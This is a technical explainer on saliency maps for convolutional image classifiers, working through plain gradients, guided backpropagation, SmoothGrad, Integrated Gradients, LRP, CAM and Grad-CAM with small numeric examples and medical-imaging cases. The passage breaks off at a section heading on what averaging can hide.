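# Saliency maps for convolutional networks: how gradient and activation methods locate the image regions behind a prediction, and where they mislead

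## What a saliency map is and how it is read from a network

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to a neural network's prediction. Most people see one as a coloured overlay, such as a red patch over one lung on a chest radiograph labelled "pneumonia". The best-known kinds come from convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image in successive layers and output one score per class. Pixel-level maps trace a class's score back to individual pixels. Region-level maps, the most familiar being Grad-CAM, combine the network's internal values into a coarser map.

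In medical imaging research, clinicians are more likely to be shown Grad-CAM than any other explanation method. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found it in 20 of the 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Across those studies, 45 of the 101 uses of explanation methods were gradient-based. The count covers research up to November 2025 and does not include a figure for hospital products.

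Reading such a map sensibly takes some knowledge of what the network computes, and above all of how long it keeps track of position.

### One radiograph, from pixels to probabilities

To a computer, a radiograph is a grid of brightness values. Developers usually shrink the image before giving it to a network. *COVID-19 and Artificial Intelligence*, for example, reduced its images from 500 by 500 pixels to 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels, and rescaled brightness from 0–255 to 0–1. Suppose one of these images is the input to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015).

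The basic operation is convolution, which applies a filter, a small grid of weights, to one patch of the image after another. At each patch, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid called a feature map. Each filter produces one feature map. For example, a 3 by 3 filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and +1 in its right column. If the brightness of a patch rises from 0.2 on the left to 0.7 on the right, as it might at the edge of a rib, the sum is 3 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1.5. The sum is 0 for an even patch and −1.5 for an edge that runs the other way, from bright to dark. The network learns the weights during training.

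The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows the convolution and sets negative values to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. The dark-to-bright edge keeps its value of 1.5, while the bright-to-dark edge drops to 0 and looks the same as blank lung in this one feature map.

ResNet-50 begins with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and moves them two pixels at a time, so each feature map has half as many rows and columns as the image. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, halves both dimensions again. Later filters work on feature maps instead of pixels, and the maps keep shrinking as their number grows.

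| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Feature maps | Image pixels per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 |
| Second stage, after max pooling | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 |

The "residual" in the network's name refers to a bypass that adds the input of each three-layer block to its output, which made very deep networks easier to train. This matters little for saliency maps, except that a signal has two routes through every block, one through the layers and one around them.

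As the grid shrinks, the patterns that activate a feature map become more complex. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined an eight-layer network and found corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, and whole objects such as dogs and keyboards in the fifth. One fifth-layer feature map responded to the grass in the background of its images rather than to the objects in the foreground.

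Each cell of the final 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square of the 224 by 224 pixel image. If the radiograph is 35 centimetres wide, that square is 5 centimetres on a side, which is large compared with many of the things a radiologist looks for. The size of the square reflects the spacing between cells, but a cell's value can depend on much more of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated that a final cell in ResNet-50 can take in a region 483 pixels across, more than twice the width of the image. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels' influence falls off from the centre of such a region in a bell curve, and that the effective region fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A cell's position is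 therefore a fair but imperfect guide to where its value came from.

Global average pooling then replaces each of the 2,048 feature maps with the mean of its 49 cells. This discards position, so a feature map with one bright cell at the top of the left lung has the same mean as one with an equally bright cell at the base of the right. Finding where a prediction came from therefore requires the feature maps from before the pooling. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layers for this reason, as the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial information.

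The network computes its class scores, also called logits, from the 2,048 means. Each score is a weighted sum of the means, using weights specific to that class. The original ResNet-50 had 1,000 classes of everyday objects; a chest-imaging network might have a dozen findings. A final function, chosen to suit the labels, turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax makes the probabilities sum to 100 per cent, so a higher score for one class lowers the probabilities of the others. It turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 67, 24 and 9 per cent. But a patient can have an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung at once. The usual choice for labels that can occur together is the sigmoid, which converts each score separately, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a primer for radiologists by Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018). It turns the same three scores into 88, 73 and 50 per cent.

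### From the score back to the pixels

A gradient states how much a score would change, per unit, if one input changed slightly. Imagine an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a class score

S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.

In a linear model with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, suppose that raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3 and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. The gradient of the score is then (3, −2), which is also the model's pair of weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates its saliency maps with a linear case like this, in which the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel.

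The gradient measures a pixel's importance in a narrow sense, as how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. This differs from how much the pixel contributes to the current score. Suppose the score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9. The first pixel has the larger gradient in magnitude, but it adds only 0.6 to the score, while the second subtracts 1.8. Saliency methods differ in which of these two quantities they are designed to measure.

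Real networks are not linear, and ReLU is enough to show what follows from that. Put two internal values between the pixels and the score:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
S = 3h₁ + 5h₂

With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 1.2, h₂ is 0 and the score is 3.6. Backpropagation works backward from the score, which changes by 3 per unit of h₁ and by 5 per unit of h₂. But the input to h₂ is −0.4, so a small change to either pixel leaves h₂ at 0, and h₂ contributes nothing to the gradient. Through h₁, the gradient is 3 × 2 = 6 for the first pixel and 3 × (−1) = −3 for the second.

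Now let the image be x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.5. Both internal values are positive, so both routes contribute to the gradients, which become 6 − 5 = 1 for the first pixel and −3 + 5 = 2 for the second. The weights have not changed, but the second pixel now matters more than the first. A gradient describes how the network behaves very close to one particular image, and it can be quite different a short distance away.

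In ResNet-50, the same calculation runs backward through every layer, starting with a 1 at the chosen class score and a 0 at every other class. Average pooling divides the signal equally among the 49 cells of each feature map. The gradient at this final grid is therefore the same in every cell of a given feature map, so a region-level saliency map taken there gets its spatial information from the feature maps' own values. In earlier layers, a convolution passes the signal back through a flipped copy of its filter, ReLU blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, and max pooling sends it only to the position that held the largest value.

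Developers also use backpropagation to train the network. In training, it computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights, which the developers then adjust to reduce the error. To make a map, they keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of one class score with respect to the pixels or the feature maps. This takes only one backward pass. Anyone with access to the trained network can therefore make a map with little computation, which is a good part of why these methods spread.

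### What comes out

A saliency map is an array of numbers. A pixel-level map of the radiograph has 224 rows and 224 columns, with one value for each pixel. A region-level map has 49 values, one for each 5-centimetre square. Software interpolates these values to the size of the image and then assigns colours. The smooth contours of a Grad-CAM overlay therefore come from interpolation and cannot show where the evidence lies within a square. *Localization of lung abnormalities on chest X-rays using self-supervised equivariant attention* objects that the 8 by 8 maps ResNet-50 produces for slightly larger radiographs contain too little spatial information to be enlarged accurately.

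A network's prediction does not determine a single correct set of importance values. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that each input has an unknown importance value but only one prediction constrains them all, so infinitely many assignments fit. Each method selects an assignment by its own rule, so two methods can disagree about the same image without either having made an arithmetical mistake.

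The main rules appeared within three years. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus published a "deconvolutional network", which runs a network's operations in reverse to project internal values back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues published the plain gradient map that December and showed that deconvolution differs from it only in how it treats ReLU. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which projects the class score onto the last feature maps. CAM works only where average pooling leads straight to the class scores. ResNet-50 has this structure, but many other networks of the time did not. In October 2016 Selvaraju and colleagues removed the restriction with Grad-CAM, which takes the weights for the feature maps from gradients.

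### Three questions that readers confuse

A saliency map can show at most where the network's evidence for a prediction lies, which may not be where the object is. Suppose the network gives the radiograph a high score for pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, and a red patch covers the top of the left lung. The patch may mark what raised the score, but that could be the drain a doctor has already put in to let the air out, rather than the air itself. The map also doesn't show why the network counts that part of the image as evidence.

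Early work on saliency maps already confused an object's location with the evidence for it. Simonyan and colleagues expected the influential pixels to match the object's location, and used their maps to draw boxes around objects. They also saw that a map might catch only the most distinctive part of an object, so they added a colour-based step to fill in the rest. Zhou and colleagues found that CAM also highlighted distinctive parts. Its maps for a hen marked mainly the head, and its maps for people brushing their teeth marked the toothbrush. These maps show the evidence for a prediction well, but they are poor outlines of the hen or person.

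To test whether a network uses the object in an image, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the prediction at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball remained in view, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. A strong activation inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the prediction depends on it.

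In medical images, saliency maps can highlight features other than the disease. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, skin markings and pen annotations as examples, and warns that the maps rarely separate what drives a prediction from what merely accompanies it. Pathologists can still use such a map, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, because a highlight on a tissue fold or a scanner artefact is a reason to suspect the model. But a highlight in the wrong place may mean either that the network relies on the wrong feature or that the map misrepresents what the network relies on, and the map looks the same in both cases.

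*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell anyone what the network does with it. Rudin shows two practically identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". This similarity is partly a fault of particular methods. Selvaraju and colleagues report near-identical maps across classes for deconvolution and the related guided backpropagation, whereas Grad-CAM marks the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog".

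Rudin's larger point still holds for the better methods. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes heat maps for bird species that highlight the head or upper body whatever the bird, without showing whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part determined the prediction. The red patch on the radiograph is no more specific, because the thin line of the collapsed lung's edge, the missing blood vessels beyond it and the shadow of a drain can all fall within the same 5-centimetre square.

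## Making pixel-level maps from gradients

Pixel-level methods differ in whether they measure the score's sensitivity to each pixel or each pixel's contribution to the score, and in how they treat ReLU and handle noise.

### The plain gradient map

Very close to a given image, a straight-line formula describes the class score well. Simonyan and colleagues built their map on this first-order approximation:

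S(x) ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each weight wᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to pixel i at that image. For the earlier two-pixel network, S = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 5 ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the formula at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4 is S ≈ 6x₁ − 3x₂. Here the formula stays exact while the first pixel is brighter than the second. A real network has so many ReLUs that even a very small change to the image switches some on or off, which changes the weights.

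Simonyan and colleagues drew the map using the size of each gradient and ignoring its sign, so the two pixels here would get 6 and 3. A colour pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and the map uses the largest. Bright pixels are therefore those where a small change would move the score most, up or down. The maps in the original paper were probably somewhat smoother than this method produces, because each was an average over ten cropped and mirrored copies of the image.

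*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports making 100 maps from a ResNet-50 in 0.78 seconds on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor. Such a map usually looks like a scatter of bright dots, denser around the object but without a clear outline. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still introduces saliency with the plain gradient, then turns to Grad-CAM because plain gradient maps tend to be noisy.

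### Passing a signal back through a ReLU

Two other early methods produce clearer pictures than the plain gradient, and they differ from it in how they handle each ReLU during the backward pass. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU layer are 2, −1 and 3, and the signals coming back from the class score to those positions are −4, 5 and 6. The −4 means raising the first value would lower the score.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
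|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal coming back | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Backpropagation passes on | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Backpropagation sets only the 5 to zero, because the ReLU at position 2 was off. Deconvolution, the method of Zeiler and Fergus, instead applies the ReLU to the returning signal, which removes the −4 and keeps the 5. Guided backpropagation applies both rules, so only the 6 remains. Of the three, only backpropagation computes a true gradient.

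To find which pattern had activated a single value deep inside a network, Zeiler and Fergus set all the other values in that layer to zero and worked back down to the pixels. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood, so they recorded those positions, which they called switches, during the forward pass. On the way back they returned each value to its recorded position, then applied the ReLU, then the flipped filters. The result resembles a small piece of the original image, with the structures that contributed most to the chosen value standing out.

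Deconvolution ignores the forward input at each ReLU, so it depends on the max-pooling switches to tie the picture to a particular image. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built networks without max pooling, and therefore without switches, and found that deconvolution gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. They added back backpropagation's test for a positive forward input, so that the pattern of active ReLUs ties the picture to the image, and called the result guided backpropagation.

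Guided backpropagation produces maps that look like crisp line drawings on an empty background. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) used a variant to inspect a network that works out which way up a photograph should be. It explains that a pixel stands out only if it has a path to the output along which every ReLU is active and every step has a positive effect. The background looks empty because most pixels have no such path.

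The method therefore leaves out evidence against a class. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

S = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the score is 1, and raising x₂ lowers it. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation still give x₂ a value of zero, because both block the signal of −1 that reaches its inner ReLU. The sharp lines in guided backpropagation's map don't show that it is accurate either, because the map looks much the same when random weights replace the trained ones. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count this result among the strongest evidence against the method.

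### Why plain gradients look noisy

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three hypotheses for the speckle in a plain gradient map. The network may actually depend on pixels scattered across the image, gradients may change abruptly as ReLUs switch on and off, or gradients may be small even for features the network relies on heavily.

In the two-pixel network, changing the image slightly, from x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.49 to x₁ = 0.49 and x₂ = 0.51, makes the gradient jump from (6, −3) to (1, 2), while the score moves only from 1.59 to 1.51. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed the same behaviour in a large image classifier. They gradually altered a photograph by an amount too small to see and tracked the gradients for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the three gradients fluctuated sharply.

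Some of the noise comes from the network's architecture. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a uniform 16 by 16 image two pixels at a time, so it covers each pixel only once. The gradient of the summed output is −1 for one pixel in every block of four and 1 for the other three, which produces a regular pattern of dots even though the image is uniform.

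Muzellec and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern of this kind in the gradients of a ResNet-50, especially after max pooling. An untrained ResNet-50 had similar fine-grained noise in its gradients, so training can't be the main cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the noise. When they filtered the finest detail out of the gradient, it predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as before. This is good evidence that much of the speckle has little to do with what the network depends on, though some of it may still matter.

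### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the gradients at x + noise

The noise is normally distributed, and the user chooses its standard deviation σ. If both pixels in the two-pixel network are 0.5, a little noise puts about half the copies on each side of the switch. The average is then about (3.5, −0.5), halfway between (6, −3) and (1, 2).

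Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The dots gather into smoother patches, mostly on the object. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random images and found these maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, but they judged this by eye, and a tidy map can still be wrong. The averaging is also slow. Muzellec and colleagues needed 46.6 seconds for 100 images.

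Averaging removes only noise that varies from copy to copy. The dots in the 16 by 16 example are the same for every input, so SmoothGrad would not remove them. Filtering the fine detail out of the gradient removes them. FORGrad, Muzellec and colleagues' version of this filtering, added about a tenth of a second per 100 plain gradient maps. It also raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.23 to 0.37 on a test that removes and restores pixels in order of their rank in the map. This gain is somewhat weaker evidence because they had tuned the filter, on separate images, to maximise the same score. Too strong a filter blurs the map until it no longer locates anything, and the best setting differs between networks and between methods.

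Adding noise also causes problems. A pure black pixel has the lowest possible brightness, so about half the noisy copies give it a value below zero, which no real image contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values, puts their share as high as 12.6 per cent, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. In work on weather forecasting, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) reports that noise in the input shifts the highlights in a convolutional network's map. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel then blurs those highlights.

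### From sensitivity to contribution

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. At x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, the two-pixel network gives 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 and −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, which add up to the score of 3.6. They do so because this network has no biases, the constants that layers add. Most real networks have biases in many layers, so the products miss part of the score. FullGrad, one of the revisions that Wang and colleagues review, also computes the contribution of the biases.

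Multiplying the gradients by the input takes little computation and makes the map look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the image can leave an edge in the map even where the gradients have none. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives an extreme case, a linear model with random weights. Its gradients look like white noise, but after multiplication by the input they look like a noisy copy of the photograph. Black pixels never appear in the map because their value is 0, so the map will not mark a black ball on a white background even if the classifier correctly recognises it.

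Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the score itself, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed. In the two-pixel network, the first internal value is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and accounts for the whole score of 3.6. The first pixel therefore gets (1.6 / 1.2) × 3.6 = 4.8 and the second gets (−0.4 / 1.2) × 3.6 = −1.2, the same as gradient times input. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods agree for ReLU networks without biases if every layer follows the basic rule. In practice, people often modify the rule, for instance by adding a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero or by giving positive contributions more weight, and they may use different rules in different layers. When a network has biases, the basic rule can also give different results for two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example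 of ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as unaffected by such rewriting, but this example shows that this is not true in general.

### Integrated Gradients

None of this helps when the gradient is zero at a pixel that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one input,

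f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. The usual term for this is saturation. SmoothGrad doesn't solve it either, because with σ = 0.2 almost no noisy copy of x = 2 lands below 1, where the function still slopes.

Integrated Gradients collects gradients along a path instead of taking them only at the image. The path is a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the image x. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′), so with an all-black baseline the picture simply brightens from black to normal. The attribution for pixel i is

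IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

A pixel's attribution is its change from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the path. For f at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

This equals the whole change in the output, from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, and a short derivation shows why it must. Write g(α) for the score at fraction α of the path. As α increases, each pixel changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

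g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is S(x) − S(x′), on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. If the baseline's score is close to zero, they add up to approximately the image's score.

#### How many steps

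Software replaces the integral with an average over points on the path. With five points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two have a gradient of 1 and three have a gradient of 0, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in score, and to add steps if the two don't match.

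*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the numerical error of the integral. A small gap therefore does not show that the baseline was sensible or that the map is useful. The gap can also be small because errors in individual attributions cancel in the sum. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which attributes a network's output to paths through its layers instead of to pixels, measured both the gap and the ranking of the top contributions on 1,012 images with a black baseline. The gap was under 1 per cent of the change in output even at the smallest step counts. The ranking needed more steps to stabilise, but at 64 steps it overlapped by more than 90 per cent with the ranking at 512 steps for the vast majority of images.

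#### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients by the axioms it satisfies. Sensitivity requires that if an image differs from the baseline in a single pixel and the score differs too, that pixel must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this at f(2). A related axiom requires zero attribution for any pixel on which the score doesn't depend. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the gradients of the overall function, and it gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions of the network to which LRP gave different attributions. It also preserves linearity, so the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.

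The original paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it instead proves uniqueness from four different sets of axioms.

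Even if only one method satisfies a set of axioms, a different set could have been chosen. Suppose the score is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 3). Along the straight path x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole change of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, changes the inputs one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each input 0.5. Both methods' attributions add up to the change in score, and both methods treat interchangeable inputs alike. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". The axioms rule out some bad maps, but they can't show that the remaining map is the one a reader needs.

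#### Pixels that match the baseline

A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, however large its gradient, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. The completeness check doesn't detect this, because the other pixels' attributions still add up to the full change in score. With a black baseline, the black parts of an object therefore don't appear on the map. On a chest radiograph, this could hide a pneumothorax, because its air is dark and the factor gets smaller as a pixel gets closer to black.

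A white baseline forces the attributions of white pixels to zero, so it has the same problem. Expected Gradients, which Wang and colleagues also describe, averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from a distribution such as the training images, so a pixel's attribution is forced to zero only if the pixel matches all of them. In practice, the baseline is a setting to choose, like the layer or colour scale.

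#### Appearance and revisions

An Integrated Gradients map is still made of fine dots, but they tend to cluster on distinctive parts of the object, and each dot keeps its positive or negative sign. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the eye. The map highlighted a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with negative values inside each lesion and positive values around its edge. From this pattern, which a map without signs would not show, they concluded that the network was relying on the boundaries of the lesions.

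Most later revisions try to reduce the remaining noise, and Wang and colleagues describe several. Split Integrated Gradients stops where the score levels off, because gradients collected beyond that point add to the map but hardly to the score. Guided Integrated Gradients (unrelated to guided backpropagation) replaces the straight line with a path that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid stretches where the gradient fluctuates. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step, so no one has to pick a baseline colour. IDGI divides the actual change in score at each step among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods still leave visible noise.

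### What each method is suited to

Muzellec and colleagues reported the times below for 100 images and a ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation needs only one backward pass, so its longer time is probably due to the software.

| Method | What a pixel's value means | Backward passes per map | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity at this exact image | 1 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive signal through active ReLUs | 1 | 8.25 |
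| SmoothGrad | Average sensitivity near the image | About 50 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | Approximate contribution to the score | 1 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the change from the baseline's score | 20 to 300 | 42.7 |

The plain gradient suits a developer who wants to check many images quickly and can tolerate speckle. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) still describes gradient and activation maps as useful for rapid inspection and debugging with access to the network's internals. SmoothGrad is worth the extra computation when a person has to look closely at a few of those images.

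Integrated Gradients is the better choice when the attribution values themselves matter. Because of completeness, a developer can add up the attributions inside the lungs and compare them with those outside, which would mean little for plain gradients. The comparison holds only relative to the chosen baseline, and the method is a poor choice where important structures have the same colour as the baseline. Gradient times input is an approximation that takes less compute, but it has the same weakness for black pixels. LRP can also divide up a score in a single backward pass, but it needs rules that fit the architecture, and anyone reporting its maps should state which rules they used.

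Deconvolution and guided backpropagation were designed to show which patterns activate a value inside a network, and they are best used for that. They are poor at explaining why a network preferred one class to another, because they suppress evidence against a class and produce nearly the same picture for different classes.

None of these maps separates texture from outline. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) does this by computing gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of small patterns of different sizes and positions. The same change works for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For a photograph of an elephant, the resulting maps marked the trunk and ears, and showed separately the fine skin texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges the network had used there.

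## Making region-level maps from feature maps

Region-level methods stop the backward calculation at the feature maps instead of carrying it on to the pixels, so their maps are coarse but have little of the speckle of pixel-level maps. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and give their common form as

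map = h(Σₖ αₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is feature map k, αₖ is its weight for the chosen class, and h is usually ReLU. Most of the methods differ in how they set the weights.

### Class activation mapping

CAM takes the weights directly from the network. It needs a network in which global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer and one linear layer turns the means into class scores. Let Aₖ(i) be the value of feature map k in cell i, Z the number of cells, wₖ the weight linking feature map k to the chosen class, and b the bias. The class score is

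S = Σₖ wₖ × [(1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i)] + b.

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the score is also

S = Σᵢ [(1/Z) Σₖ wₖAₖ(i)] + b.

The bracket now holds one number per cell, and these numbers are the map. Take two feature maps with four cells each:

A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]]
A₂ = [[0, 2], [0, 2]]

Both feature maps have a mean of 1. If the weights for "pneumothorax" are 3 and −1 and the bias is 0, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The top-left cell contributes 3 × 4 / 4 = 3, each cell on the right contributes −1 × 2 / 4 = −0.5, and the bottom-left cell contributes nothing. The map is [[3, −0.5], [0, −0.5]], and its values add up to the score of 2.

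The bias has no position, so it can't appear in the map. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. They also summed the cells instead of averaging them. This multiplies the whole map by Z, the number of cells, but the displayed map stays the same because the software rescales it.

This split of the score is exact only from the last feature maps onwards. It doesn't show which pixels produced the 4 in the top-left cell, and some of them may lie outside the cell's square.

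ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all have the structure that CAM needs, according to Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. AlexNet and VGG lack it because they pass the last feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every input value has its own weight to every output. To use CAM on these two networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. The share of images that VGG misclassified rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. AlexNet's rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9 per cent. CAM also explains only the converted network, which may not rely on the same evidence as the original.

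Each class has its own weights, so the map changes with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM replaces the linear layer's weights with averaged gradients, so it works without retraining on networks that CAM can't handle. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map as follows.

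1. Run the image through the network and pick a class score S and a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Backpropagate from S to that layer, which gives a gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i) for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Apply ReLU to the totals.
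6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation and colour it.

For a ResNet-50, step 2 produces 100,352 gradients, step 3 reduces them to 2,048 weights, and step 4 produces 49 values.

On a CAM architecture, the result is the CAM map with its negative values removed. Raising Aₖ(i) by 1 raises the mean of feature map k by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z, whichever cell it is. All Z gradients in a feature map are therefore equal, and so is their average:

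αₖ = wₖ/Z.

The weighted sum in step 4 is then Σₖ wₖAₖ(i) divided by the constant Z. In the pneumothorax example, the gradients are 0.75 throughout the first feature map and −0.25 throughout the second. The weighted sum is [[3, −0.5], [0, −0.5]], as before, and ReLU turns it into [[3, 0], [0, 0]].

The values now add up to 3 although the score is 2, because ReLU has removed the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because they wanted to show only the evidence for a class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other objects. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. This is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but it doesn't show that the negative cells misrepresented the network. A reader who wants to know what lowered a score needs those cells. Reversing the sign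 of the gradients before step 3 produces a map of only the evidence against the class, which in the example would be [[0, 0.5], [0, 0.5]].

The score in step 1 can be any output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a visual question-answering network what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

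### What averaging can hide

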